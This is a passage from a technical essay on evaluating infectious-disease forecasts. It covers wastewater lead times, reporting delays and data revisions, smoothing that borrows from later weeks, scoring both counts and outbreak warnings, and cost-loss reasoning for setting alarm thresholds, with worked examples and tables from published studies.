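A signal that leads hospital admissions may still not improve forecasts of them. Radermacher, Thiel and colleagues (2025), in *Wastewater as an early indicator for short-term forecasting COVID-19 hospitalization in Germany*, found that wastewater data correlated best with German hospital admissions eight days later. The correlation was 0.86 at eight days and 0.81 with no shift, and the confidence intervals overlapped, so the exact lead is quite uncertain. They then forecast admissions seven days ahead, where an eight-day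 lead ought to help. A standard time-series model (ARIMA) that used only past admissions had an average error of 4.8%, and adding wastewater data raised the error to 5.4%.

Radermacher and colleagues suggest that the two series mostly carry the same information. Wastewater did reasonably well as a substitute, since a model that used only wastewater had an error of 6.7%. That could be useful where hospital data arrive slowly or not at all.

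Results from Virginia look more favourable. Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *EpiFlow*, found that wastewater mostly led COVID-19 admissions by one to two weeks during surges, although at other times the relationship weakened or reversed. They refitted a model every week to predict admissions from recent values of both series. During surges, the model's 95% intervals for four weeks ahead contained 66% of observations, compared with 43% for an ARIMA model without wastewater and 44% for one with it. Much of the gain may therefore come from the type of model rather than from the wastewater data.

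### When the lead reaches an official

Researchers usually date a wastewater sample by the day someone collected it and an admission by the day the patient arrived. An official learns of both later. The lead that the official actually gets is:

Usable lead = lead by date of event + delay in reporting the counts − delay in reporting the signal

If virus levels in sewage rise eight days before hospital admissions do, and wastewater results take six days to reach officials while admissions data take two, the usable lead is 8 + 2 − 6 = 4 days.

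The same formula shows why a lead can look too long when a researcher dates cases by the day they appear in official reports but dates wastewater by the day of sampling. The lead then includes the delay in reporting cases but not the delay in getting wastewater results. *Machine learning-enabled wastewater-based surveillance for emerging pathogen detection and monitoring* similarly attributes part of the apparent lead to slow clinical reporting rather than earlier biological detection.

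Reporting schedules sometimes delay wastewater results. *Evaluation of wastewater surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 in a prison population* describes a Welsh programme whose laboratory had results within 24 to 48 hours, but staff received them five to seven days after sampling because the programme reported only once a week. Reporting each result as it came in would have saved about four days. In Germany, most treatment plants' results appear within a week, but some take several weeks. Radermacher and colleagues assumed no delay, and say that their findings therefore describe an ideal case.

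Adiga and colleagues tested the effect of delay by withholding the latest one or two weeks of wastewater data and forecasting again. The forecasts got worse but still beat the ARIMA model without wastewater. *The impact of signal variability on COVID-19 epidemic growth rate estimation* used Scottish data to re-estimate growth rates as each new sample arrived, as an official would have to. It found that wastewater revealed changes only about two days earlier than hospital admissions.

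### Counts that nobody had yet

Revisions distort timing in the same way. Suppose the first report for each week in the worked example contains only 70% of the cases, and the rest arrive a week later. The first report for week 5 shows 28 cases, so the persistence forecast stays below 40. The first report for week 6 shows 42, so the alarm goes out after week 6. An evaluator who later runs the same forecast on the final counts will conclude that the alarm went out after week 5, a week before anyone could have issued it.

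A prominent result shows how much this can change a score. Google's system for writing forecasting code, described earlier, had an average WIS 11% lower than the official ensemble's for COVID-19 admissions in 2024–25. The system worked from the final admissions data, whereas the teams behind the ensemble had submitted their forecasts using whatever hospitals had reported by that week. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, obtained the forecasts from Google's researchers and sorted them by how much the latest count available on the forecast date later changed:

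| Later revision of the latest count | Share of forecasts | Google's WIS relative to the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

Google's system was 31% better than the ensemble where revisions changed the counts by more than a quarter, but no better where the counts barely changed. The nine combinations of state and week with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, accounted for 20% of the overall difference between the two. Forecasts dated December 28, 2024, when holiday reporting was poor, accounted for 28%.

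Bracher and Funk conclude that almost all of the 11% gain came from the revised data. Still, matching the ensemble is an achievement, and the system has since done well in live forecasting.

The remedy is to test each forecast using the data as they stood on the forecast date and score it against the final count. *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022) calls this simulated real-time forecasting. It requires someone to have saved a copy of the data every week. The copies need to include the forecasts' inputs as well as the case counts, because *Back2Future* (2021) found that both the counts and the digital signals used to predict them were substantially revised during the pandemic.

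A forecast test can be out of sample without being real-time. In *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data*, Alhassan, Karami and colleagues (2025) made 133 weekly forecasts of virus levels in US wastewater with each of 11 models, fitting every model only to the ten weeks before the forecast. But all the data came from a single CDC release in October 2024, so the forecasts for spring 2022 used figures as CDC published them more than two years later.

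Another approach is to drop the affected forecasts. For COVID-19 in the United States, *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) describes a check that removed 531 of 19,256 combinations of place, date and horizon because of outliers or because officials later revised a recent count. This is a sensible way to see whether anomalies drive a ranking of models, but it would be a poor way to test an alarm, because officials have to make decisions in those weeks without knowing which counts will change.

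### Averages that borrow from later weeks

A centred average uses counts from later weeks, which would not have been available at the time, even if no counts are ever revised. In the worked example, a centred three-week average reaches 40 cases in week 5, using the counts for weeks 4 to 6. A trailing average, which uses the current week and the two before it, reaches 40 in week 6 from the same three counts. The centred average seems to detect the outbreak a week earlier only because its result is dated to the middle week instead of the last.

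Germany's wastewater programme publishes a curve smoothed with a centred window, so each value depends partly on later measurements. Radermacher and colleagues replaced it with a curve that used only the previous four weeks, because a forecaster could not have had the published version on the day. Adiga and colleagues also used a centred filter, but they reran it each time a new measurement arrived, with a special calculation for the most recent weeks, so each estimate used only the data available at the time.

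Trailing averages have the opposite effect because they delay whatever they smooth. When Radermacher and colleagues compared wastewater with a trailing seven-day average of admissions instead of the daily figures, the apparent lead grew from eight days to ten. A trailing seven-day average runs about three days behind the daily counts, which would explain the extra two days even if the warning came no earlier.

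A detection threshold can also be set with data that would not have been available when the alarm was raised. Spreco, Eriksson and colleagues (2017), in *Integrated Detection and Prediction of Influenza Activity for Real-Time Surveillance*, report that their method detected the 2008–09 flu season in a Swedish county on the day it began. They had set the alarm threshold using data that included the same season. A fair test would have set it on earlier seasons and then applied it to the next one.

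The forecasts for hospitals in Santiago have several of these problems. Henríquez and colleagues say they used only information available up to each day, but they describe smoothing daily admissions with a 15-day average that extends seven days ahead. Those seven days haven't happened yet on the forecast date, so the most recent part of the curve must either use a shorter window or include later data. They also define the true peak as the highest point of the smoothed curve, which is easier to predict than the busiest day on the wards.

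Even so, the warnings were less dependable than the average lead suggests. Across the four hospitals, the forecasts settled on a peak date an average of 34 to 43 days before the peak. But of the seven hospital winters in 2023 and 2024 that had a forecast two weeks before the peak, three had a predicted date that was wrong by at least three weeks. At one hospital in 2023, the forecast made two weeks before the June 21 peak put the peak on May 25, which had already passed.

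## The same forecasts scored on counts and on warnings

Most researchers who test epidemic forecasts score only the counts. *EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 forecasting methods on 40 epidemic datasets, but all four of its measures are errors in the number of cases, so a health department couldn't use the results to learn which method would have raised an alarm. The *Flusion* team (2024), whose model combines several sources of flu data, submitted counts to FluSight in 2023–24 but skipped FluSight's direction-of-change task.

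A few researchers have scored both. Sometimes the method with the best counts also gave the best warnings, and sometimes it gave the worst.

### Dengue alerts in Yogyakarta

Satoto, Pascawati and colleagues (2026) report high scores for both case counts and outbreak warnings in *AI-based prediction of dengue incidence using climatic, environmental, and socio-demographic factors*. They predicted monthly dengue cases in the five districts of Yogyakarta, Indonesia, from weather, land use and population density. Their model was a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. They fitted it to data from 2017–2021 and tested it on data from 2022. It had an R-squared of 0.86 and an RMSE of 5.7 cases on the test data, compared with 0.64 and 9.5 for a conventional regression model.

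They then issued alerts for months in which they expected a district's cases to exceed the 75th percentile of its past counts. One month ahead, the alerts had a month-level sensitivity of 0.82, a specificity of 0.76 and a PPV of 0.69, which corresponds to a Matthews correlation of about 0.56. Roughly 39% of months in the test year were high-case months. A 75th-percentile threshold implies a quarter, and in a year with that rate the PPV would fall to 0.53.

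The R-squared is good evidence that the random forest predicted the 2022 counts better than the regression did, with about a third of the squared error. It is much weaker evidence that the model tracked changes in dengue within any one district. Satoto and colleagues pooled the five districts, so part of the 0.86 comes from predicting which districts usually have more cases. Land use and population density would be enough to predict that, because they differ between districts and hardly change from month to month.

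They also did not score a persistence forecast, which would reach 0.86 too if the pooled counts in consecutive months had a correlation of 0.93. That is high for monthly data, but possible when some districts always have more dengue than others. *Multi-model approach to understand and predict past and future dengue epidemic dynamics* gives the same warning about dengue forecasts in general, and says that repeating past values can also get a reasonably good WIS.

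The random forest underestimated the peaks. A random forest averages past outcomes, so it can't predict a count higher than the highest in its training data. Satoto and colleagues also describe clipping outliers to limits taken from the training years. If they clipped the case counts as well as the inputs, the highest count the model could predict was lower still. If they clipped the 2022 counts, they calculated R-squared against data with the peaks cut off.

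Underpredicting a peak affects alerts less than counts, because a forecast far below the peak can still be above the alert threshold. So the alerts could be fairly good even though the model's count forecasts were worst in the largest outbreaks.

It is less clear that the warnings came a month early. The model used rainfall from earlier months, but its other weather inputs described conditions close to the time of prediction. If those conditions were from the month being predicted, an official would have needed to know the next month's temperature and humidity to issue the alert.

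Satoto and colleagues scored alerts only for the random forest, not the regression, so their study can't show whether raising R-squared from 0.64 to 0.86 improved the warnings.

### Dengue in three cities

*Weekly dengue forecasts in Iquitos, Peru; San Juan, Puerto Rico; and Singapore* (2020) compares several methods at predicting both case counts and outbreak weeks, four and twelve weeks ahead, using the last four years of each city's record as test data. The researchers scored predicted counts by the MAE divided by the average weekly count. They defined an outbreak week as one with a count more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean of the training data, and scored outbreak forecasts by the Matthews correlation.

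These are the results four weeks ahead, for models that could use recent case counts:

| | Iquitos | San Juan | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Count error (lower is better)** | | | |
| Random forest | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Poisson regression | 1.02 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| ARIMA | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| **Matthews correlation for outbreaks (higher is better)** | | | |
| Random forest | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
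| Random forest with flags | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Logistic regression | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.57 |

In all three cities, the random forest had the lowest count error but also the lowest Matthews correlation. Choosing a method by count error would therefore have meant picking the one with the worst outbreak warnings.

The counts and warnings came from separate models, however. The researchers trained one random forest to predict the number of cases and another to predict whether a week would be an outbreak week. Likewise, they used Poisson regression for counts and logistic regression for outbreaks. For the outbreak models, they discarded ordinary weeks from the training data until half of the remaining weeks were outbreak weeks. The table therefore shows that a method good at one task can be poor at the other, but not how one set of forecasts scores on both. Raising alarms directly from the random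 forest's predicted counts might have worked better than its outbreak model did.

Much of the difference came from how the model used its inputs. The version with flags replaced measurements such as rainfall with yes-or-no flags, each marking values above or below a level associated with higher or lower outbreak risk. With the same data and kind of forest, this raised the Matthews correlation in every city. In Iquitos and San Juan, the version with flags tended to predict outbreaks that started too early and ended too late, and these errors counted as false alarms.

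The scores also depended on the forecast horizon. Twelve weeks ahead, logistic regression's Matthews correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.60 in San Juan and from 0.57 to 0.09 in Singapore, while the random forest with flags stayed steady at 0.61 and 0.30. A department planning to spray against mosquitoes twelve weeks ahead would therefore have chosen a different model from one that wanted four weeks' notice.

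In Singapore, ARIMA's count error fell from 0.58 four weeks ahead to 0.40 twelve weeks ahead, which made it the best method there. Forecasts seldom improve at longer range, so this was probably luck. The test years in Singapore included an unprecedented epidemic that began in 2013, and every method struggled with it.

### COVID-19 hotspots

An outbreak threshold shows whether cases are high. Researchers can also base a warning on how fast cases are growing, which is closer to what officials want to know early in a wave.

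In *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) scored case forecasts by WIS and hotspot predictions by AUC, one to three weeks ahead, for 306 hospital regions in the United States from June to December 2020. They called a region a hotspot if its cases over seven days were at least 25% higher than in the previous seven days, which was true about 27% of the time. They started with a simple model that used only recent case rates, then added one extra source of data at a time, such as insurance claims or Google searches, and measured the gain.

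The two scores gave mostly similar results. In general, all five sources helped with both tasks, and they helped less at longer horizons. The two most useful sources for both tasks were the share of outpatient visits with confirmed COVID-19 and the share of doctor visits for COVID-like illness.

One source also measured visits for COVID-like symptoms but came from a different insurance database. It greatly improved hotspot predictions but hardly improved case forecasts. McDonald and colleagues traced this difference to late insurance claims, which made the latest figures unreliable. When they repeated the test with final data, the source improved case forecasts as much as the best sources did. It also improved case forecasts when they averaged the WIS with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to a few very bad forecasts.

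A few large errors probably explain the difference in scores. A hotspot prediction is a probability between 0 and 1, which limits how wrong a bad input can make it, whereas a predicted case rate can be wrong by any amount.

Even where the scores agreed, they did not show that the extra data gave better warning, because the gains came mainly when cases were flat or falling. When cases were rising, only Google searches for loss of smell or taste improved the case forecasts on average. The researchers assumed that the search data was available immediately, but in 2020 it took at least a week to appear.

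AUC can hide this problem because it improves when a model gives quiet regions a lower probability of a surge, even if the model catches no more surges. McDonald and colleagues also left out regions with fewer than 30 cases in the previous week, which sensibly avoids noise but excludes many outbreaks at their start.

### Surge ratios and surge labels

Raghuvamsi, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of multimodal data in forecasting SARS-COV-2 case surges*, calculated a surge ratio for several countries by dividing one week's COVID-19 cases by the previous week's. They sorted the ratios into five labels, with boundaries at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. They scored predicted ratios by MAE and predicted labels by accuracy and F1, which combines sensitivity and PPV.

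The ratio and the label were easy to predict in largely the same countries. Whether combining data sources, such as mobility and case counts, helped depended on the score. Using two sources instead of one improved the label forecasts in the United Kingdom and Brazil but made them worse in the United States. For the ratio, a single source was slightly better.

The boundaries between labels may be the cause. In a steady week the ratio is close to 1, so a tiny error can change its label. Most models had an MAE between 0.15 and 0.4, large enough to make many labels a matter of chance. The test period also lasted only about 22 weeks, so two weeks with a different label would change a country's accuracy by nine percentage points.

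This study has a more serious possible flaw. The formula Raghuvamsi and colleagues print for a given week's surge ratio divides the previous week's cases by those of the week before that. The models' inputs came from those same two weeks. If the researchers calculated the ratio that way, a model given case counts could have found it by division, and its score would not show whether it could give early warning.

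### Increasing, stable or decreasing

The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which is responsible for controlling infectious disease in England, gives the health service forecasts of both the number of hospital admissions on each of the next 14 days and the trend direction, meaning the probabilities that admissions will be decreasing, stable or increasing. Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) scored both kinds of forecast for influenza and COVID-19 in *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*.

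To find the direction, the agency compares the latest seven-day average of admissions with the average it forecasts 14 days later. A rise of 20% or more is an increase, a fall of 20% or more is a decrease, and anything between is stable. The 20% threshold comes from a common rule that a 10% change in a week is meaningful, since two weekly rises of 10% compound to 21%. The models produce many simulated futures, so if 350 out of 500 show an increase, the forecast probability of an increase is 70%.

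Kennedy and colleagues scored these probabilities with the ranked probability score (RPS), which works like the CRPS but with ordered categories instead of counts. For three categories it is:

RPS = [(P₁ − O₁)² + (P₂ − O₂)²] / 2

P₁ is the forecast probability of a decrease, and P₂ is the probability of a decrease or a stable trend. O₁ and O₂ are 1 if the corresponding outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

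Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a decrease, 20% of a stable trend and 70% of an increase, so that P₁ is 0.1 and P₂ is 0.3. The RPS is 0.05 if admissions increase, 0.25 if they are stable and 0.65 if they decrease. The RPS penalizes being wrong by two categories more than being wrong by one, while the share of correct directions treats both errors the same.

The same rule can be applied to the worked example's one-week-ahead forecasts by measuring change from the latest count. Forecast A always predicts no change, so its direction is always "stable". It is right in 9 of the 16 weeks and has an RPS of 0.22. Forecast B gets the direction right in 13 weeks and has an RPS of 0.09, although its RMSE is much worse (14.4 cases against 10.0). With a 10% rule instead of 20%, Forecast A would be right in only 6 weeks and Forecast B in 15, because small changes around the peak would no longer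 count as stable.

### England's winter forecasts

To judge the agency's ensemble, Kennedy and colleagues reran all its models for the whole winter and combined them in every possible group of three. The agency's national influenza ensemble was 47% better than the average of these groups on counts, scored by weighted interval score (WIS) per head of population, but 22% worse on direction.

The COVID-19 ensemble scored 43% worse than its rivals on counts and 280% worse on direction. The second gap may be less serious than it looks, because small differences become large percentages when the rivals' scores are close to zero, and COVID-19 admissions were nearly flat that winter.

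Whether the count and direction scores agreed also depended on which models the influenza ensemble was compared with. The ensemble scored 58% better on counts and 41% better on direction than the individual models the agency was running at the time.

The forecast horizon may explain part of the split for influenza. The count score averages all 14 days of the forecast, including the relatively easy first few, while the direction score covers only day 14.

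The Christmas break may matter more, because the agency issued no forecasts over the holiday, when influenza peaked. The groups of three forecast those weeks and did badly. If their season averages include the break, the agency's ensemble gained an advantage by missing the hardest weeks. That advantage would be greatest on counts, because WIS is largest when admissions are highest.

The rerun models, however, had the benefit of hindsight, since they used revised data and the settings the agency had chosen by the end of the season. That should have helped them on both scores, so it doesn't explain why the ensemble did better on one and worse on the other.

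The direction the ensemble rated most likely was correct in 63% of national influenza forecasts and 56% of national COVID-19 forecasts. For local health areas, the figures were 51% and 35%. Kennedy and colleagues compare these with 33% for random guessing, which is too easy a test. Always answering "stable" would probably have been right far more than 33% of the time for COVID-19, just as Forecast A is right 56% of the time in the worked example.

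The RPS needs a baseline for the same reason. Kennedy and colleagues report the ensemble's national average as 0.161 for influenza and 0.163 for COVID-19. Another passage in their paper gives 0.271 and 0.188, but the paper elsewhere reports those figures as the averages for individual models. A forecaster who gave each direction a one-third chance every week would score 0.11 in stable weeks and 0.28 in all others. If 70% of weeks were stable, that forecaster would average 0.16 without using any data.

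For influenza, the prediction intervals' coverage was usually higher than it needed to be, but it dropped to its lowest point in mid-November, when admissions began to rise sooner than expected.

### Choosing an ensemble by two scores

Most teams build an ensemble using one score and hope it will do well on others. Areed and colleagues, for example, weighted the five models in their Mekong Delta ensemble by how well each had predicted dengue counts, measured by CRPS, and then used the same ensemble to predict outbreaks.

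The agency's users had not agreed on which score mattered more, since some needed the number of admissions and others the direction. Kennedy and colleagues therefore used a Pareto analysis to show the choice between the two scores. It discards any option that another option beats on one score without losing on the other. The remaining options form the Pareto front, where moving from one option to another improves one score only by making the other worse.

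They averaged each score over the season, giving half the weight to the national forecast and a quarter each to the regional and local ones. For influenza, only two groups of three models were on the front. Both included a random walk model, which predicts roughly no change, and a model that assumes admissions will grow as they typically did at that time in past years. The third member was a curve-fitting model in one group and exponential smoothing in the other. For COVID-19, three groups were on the front, and all included a random walk.

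So the trade-off was fairly small, at least among the best groups. Replacing one of its three models moved an influenza ensemble from one end of the front to the other. Different weights might have changed which groups were on the front. When the researchers treated the national, regional and local scores as six separate goals, the fronts grew to four groups for influenza and seven for COVID-19.

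The analysis also helped identify models to drop. The COVID-19 groups farthest from the front all contained an experimental model that projected the growth rate forward. Adding it to a group made the count score up to 50% worse around December, though the model did better than average near the end of the season. The agency has since retired it. Models based on growth rates tended to help while an epidemic was rising or falling, and models with flat forecasts tended to help around the influenza peak. An ensemble chosen by its season average therefore may not be the best one for the first weeks of a rise.

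A Pareto front can only reflect the scores that go into it. Here are three forecasts for the worked example, including the one that is perfect except that it stays at 10 cases through the onset:

| | RMSE | Weeks with the right direction | RPS | Alarm for the onset? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 10.0 | 9 of 16 | 0.22 | no |
| Forecast B | 14.4 | 13 of 16 | 0.09 | yes |
| Exact except for 10 cases in weeks 4 and 5 | 7.9 | 14 of 16 | 0.09 | no |

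On RMSE and RPS, the Pareto front contains only the last forecast. It has the lowest RMSE and ties with Forecast B on RPS, because its two bad weeks add exactly as much to its score as three slightly wrong directions add to B's. Yet in week 5, when cases double from 20 to 40, it predicts a fall. If an official added a third goal, an alarm for the onset, Forecast B would return to the front.

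## Weighing missed outbreaks against false alarms

An official who receives Forecast A, the persistence forecast, still has to decide how many predicted cases should set off an alarm. In the worked example, which has seven outbreak weeks, a trigger of 20 cases gives three false alarms and no misses, a trigger of 40 gives one false alarm and one miss, and a trigger of 50 gives no false alarms and two misses. The best trigger depends on how much worse it is to miss an outbreak week than to prepare for one that never comes, which can't be worked out from the case counts.

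### The cost-loss model

Meteorologists have faced the same problem with icy roads and heavy rain, and have used a simple model for it since the early twentieth century. Richardson describes the model in *Predictability and economic value*. Acting costs C whether or not the event happens, and prevents the whole loss L that the event would otherwise cause.

Suppose an outbreak has probability q and costs L if nobody prepares for it. Preparing costs C whether or not the outbreak happens, and doing nothing costs qL on average, so preparing is cheaper on average whenever q is greater than C/L. If opening an extra ward costs $10,000 and an outbreak without it costs $100,000, the hospital should open the ward whenever the chance of an outbreak is above 10%. The 30% trigger that Lowe and colleagues used in Barbados would suit a health department for which an unprepared outbreak costs a little over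 three times as much as preparing.

For Forecast A, the total expense over the sixteen weeks is 10C with a trigger of 20 cases, 7C + L with a trigger of 40, and 5C + 2L with a trigger of 50. The 20-case trigger is therefore the least expensive when C/L is below 1/3, the 40-case trigger when C/L is between 1/3 and 1/2, and the 50-case trigger when C/L is above 1/2.

The same arithmetic shows when an alarm system is worth following at all. Take the alarm system from the discussion of base rates, with a sensitivity of 0.82 and a specificity of 0.76, in a place where 10% of periods have an outbreak. In 100 periods it gives 8.2 hits, 1.8 misses and 21.6 false alarms. Anyone who follows the alarms pays for acting 29.8 times and suffers the loss 1.8 times. With L at $100,000, the expense over 100 periods, in thousands of dollars, is:

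| Cost of acting | C/L | Never act | Always act | Follow the alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 200 | 240 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 478 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 776 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,372 |

Following the alarms is better than never acting only if C/L is below 0.28, the PPV, because acting on an alarm costs C and has a 0.28 probability of averting the loss L. If C/L is below 0.026, which is one minus the NPV, it makes sense to act all the time and ignore the alarms, because an outbreak still occurs in 2.6% of the periods without an alarm.

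These limits change with the base rate. The same system would be worth following for C/L between 0.012 and 0.15 if 5% of periods had an outbreak, and between 0.13 and 0.69 if 39% did. A department with a ratio of 0.2 should therefore follow the alarms where the base rate is 39% and ignore them where it is 5%.

Richardson measures a forecast's value as what it saves compared with the cheaper of always acting and never acting, divided by what perfect forecasts would save. For the alarm system above, with a 10% base rate and a C/L of 0.10, that is (1,000 − 478) / (1,000 − 100), or 0.58. A system's value is always highest when C/L equals the base rate, as it does here, and that highest value equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one, the Youden index. Singh and colleagues chose their Malaysian dengue rule by the Youden index, so their rule was the best one for a department whose C/L was about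 16%, the share of outbreak weeks in their data. A department with a different C/L might have been better off with another rule.

A forecaster can publish a probability without knowing anyone's costs, and each user can then choose their own threshold for acting. Richardson compared yes-or-no forecasts with probability forecasts, using European forecasts, made five days ahead, of more than 1 mm of rain in a day. A single yes-or-no forecast gave users with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.3 some 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, but it was useless to anyone with a ratio below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probability forecasts were worth more to every user and had value for a much wider range of them. Choosing thresholds this way works only if the probabilities are calibrated or are corrected using past results.

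### When acting prevents only part of the loss

Very few public health measures prevent a whole outbreak. Zhu, Toth and colleagues (2001), in *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts*, deal with this by splitting the loss into a part that acting can prevent and a part that it can't. The second part drops out of the comparison, because the user suffers it either way. If a is the share of the loss that acting averts, the rule becomes:

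Act when the outbreak probability is greater than C / (a × L)

The alarm system above is worth following when C/L is between about 0.026 and 0.28 if acting averts the whole loss, but only between about 0.010 and 0.11 if acting averts 40% of it. A hospital that would spend $15,000 on each alarm to avoid a $100,000 loss has a C/L of 0.15, so it should follow the alarms if acting works perfectly and ignore them if acting averts 40% of the loss.

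Lead time also affects the calculation, because a late alarm leaves less loss to prevent. In the worked example, when counts arrive two weeks late, 44% of the outbreak's cases occur before Forecast A's alarm. If the loss is proportional to cases, acting on that alarm can avert at most 56% of the loss. An alarm that averts half as much because it comes later has to be right twice as often to justify the same spending.

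People may also ignore the alarm. Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* adds a compliance rate, the probability that anyone acts on a warning. If compliance is the same for every trigger, low compliance reduces the savings but doesn't change the best trigger. The best trigger can change if false alarms make people stop listening. Suppose a stricter version of the alarm system has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95. With C at $10,000, L at $100,000 and full compliance, it saves $495,000 over 100 periods compared with never acting, while the original system saves $522,000. But if people acted on only half of the original system's alarms and 80% of the stricter system's, the original would save $261,000 and the stricter one $396,000.

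L is hard to estimate when some of the loss is deaths, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge can't be expressed in dollars. But officials who set a trigger imply a figure for L even if they refuse to name one. A department that acts at a 50% chance of an outbreak and not at 40% is behaving as if acting cost about half of what it would save. Richardson lists cost-to-loss ratios for weather decisions, such as 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. If health departments have ratios that low, most of them should accept many false alarms for each real outbreak.

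### Designating areas as high risk

In *Adaptive metrics for an evolving pandemic*, Bilinski, Salomon and Hatfield (2023) applied this reasoning to COVID-19 risk levels in US states and counties. CDC's Community Levels rated areas as low, medium or high risk based on cases, hospital admissions and the share of hospital beds occupied by COVID-19 patients. To give a designation a specific meaning, the researchers tried to predict whether an area would have more than one COVID-19 death per 100,000 people per week three weeks later. They argue that with less notice, interventions would come too late to affect severe outcomes.

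They describe preferences with a weight, which is the net benefit of acting when mortality will be high divided by the cost of acting needlessly. An area counts as high risk when its predicted probability of high mortality exceeds 1/(1 + weight). If acting costs the same whether or not mortality turns out to be high, this threshold equals C/(a × L).

| Preference | Weight | Probability needed for "high risk" |
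|---|---|---|
| "Don't cry wolf" | 0.5 | 2/3 |
| "Neutral" | 1 | 1/2 |
| "Better safe than sorry" | 2 | 1/3 |

The neutral weight gives ordinary accuracy, so using accuracy implies that acting costs half of what it would avert. Even a "better safe than sorry" policy calls for action rather less readily than the orchard owners' policy does.

Bilinski and colleagues compared fixed thresholds with adaptive ones, for which they refitted a regression every week to the most recent weeks whose outcomes were known. They chose the best version of each method on data from 2021 and tested it on the first nine months of 2022. For states, with the neutral weight, fixed thresholds on cases, admissions and beds were 83–87% accurate in 2021 but only 45–68% accurate in 2022. The accuracy of the adaptive versions fell less, from 86–89% to 77–83%. The best adaptive versions were more accurate than CDC's levels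 by 12 percentage points for states and 6 for counties.

Fixed thresholds failed because the link between admissions and deaths changed as immunity grew and new variants spread. A threshold of five weekly admissions per 100,000 people was over 90% accurate for states in three of the six quarters but less than 50% accurate in mid-2022.

A much simpler rule, the persistence forecast, assumes that an area with high mortality now will still have it in three weeks. It beat every fixed threshold for states in 2022 and came within about six points of the best adaptive method. Persistence forecasts can't warn of a rise, but Bilinski and colleagues say that their own designations are not leading indicators of future surges either, and compare them to a fire alarm that goes off once a surge has begun. In their simulations, adaptive thresholds had no advantage when the link between admissions and deaths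 stayed constant, and did worse than fixed ones when waves were extremely sharp.

2 Minute Medicine's *The CDC implements a community level metrics program to inform COVID-19 policy* summarises an earlier evaluation of the CDC's levels. Lower thresholds had higher sensitivity, while the CDC's thresholds had higher specificity and positive predictive value. The evaluators concluded that value choices are unavoidable.

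### Scoring forecasts by how they would share out supplies

Forecasts also guide decisions other than whether to raise an alarm. Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, consider a national agency that must divide a fixed stock of supplies, such as ventilators, among many places. The allocation score is the unmet need that results from following a forecast, minus the need that no division of the stock could have met.

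Suppose a ministry has 100 ventilators for two districts, and the forecaster expects four times as much need in the second district as in the first. If the two forecasts have the same shape, the best plan is to send 20 to the first and 80 to the second, which makes the chance of running out equal in both. If 10 patients in the first district and 100 in the second then need a ventilator, this plan leaves 20 patients without one. With perfect foresight, the ministry would have sent 10 and 90, leaving 10 patients without one. The allocation score is the difference, which is 10. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

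The allocation score is proper, because a forecaster who reports honest beliefs gets the allocation that those beliefs imply is best. But it measures only how well the forecaster predicted each place's need relative to the others. Predicting twice as much need in both districts would have led to the same plan and the same score, so an allocation score can't show whether a forecaster would have raised an alarm in time.

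Gerding and colleagues tested the score on forecasts of state hospital admissions from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub during the first Omicron wave. They assumed a national supply for 15,000 patients a day, which was too little at the peak and more than enough before and after it. They also scored a plan that used no forecast and shared supplies in proportion to population. These are some of the averages over 13 weeks, for forecasts 14 days ahead:

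| Method | Allocation score | WIS |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 389 | 70 |
| Share by population | 464 | – |
| CU-select | 502 | 81 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 526 | 67 |
| Persistence baseline | 594 | 93 |

The hub's ensemble was the only forecast that beat sharing by population, even though JHUAPL-SLPHospEns had the best WIS. The two rankings were broadly similar, with the same four models at the top in a different order.

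The rankings by WIS and by allocation score differed more in single weeks. For January 3, 2022, near the peak, JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best WIS of ten models but the third-worst allocation score. Allocating by its forecasts would have sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select's forecasts were too low nearly everywhere, which hurt its WIS, but they were closer to the right proportions across states, and it got the best allocation score.

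The exercise was hypothetical, and the score leaves out fairness between places and any supplies, such as vaccines, that would change how many people fall ill. The teams also didn't know they would be scored this way. Gerding and colleagues had to reconstruct full probability distributions from the quantiles teams submitted, and they show that doing this after submission makes the score improper. They suggest that a hub could avoid the problem by asking teams to submit allocations.

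### Errors that a hospital can absorb

Marshall, Parker and Gardner (2024), in *When are predictions useful?*, build a different decision into a score. A hospital can correct for a small forecast error by moving beds and staff, but beyond some point it can't recover, and it then hardly matters how large the error was. They call that point the utility threshold, δ. For a single predicted number, the score is:

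Contextual relative error = the smaller of |forecast − observed| / δ and 1

A score of 0 means a perfect forecast and 1 means a useless one. The Weighted Contextual Interval Score (WCIS) extends this score to prediction intervals. It multiplies each interval score by α/(2δ), caps the result at 1, and averages the capped scores with the median's score.

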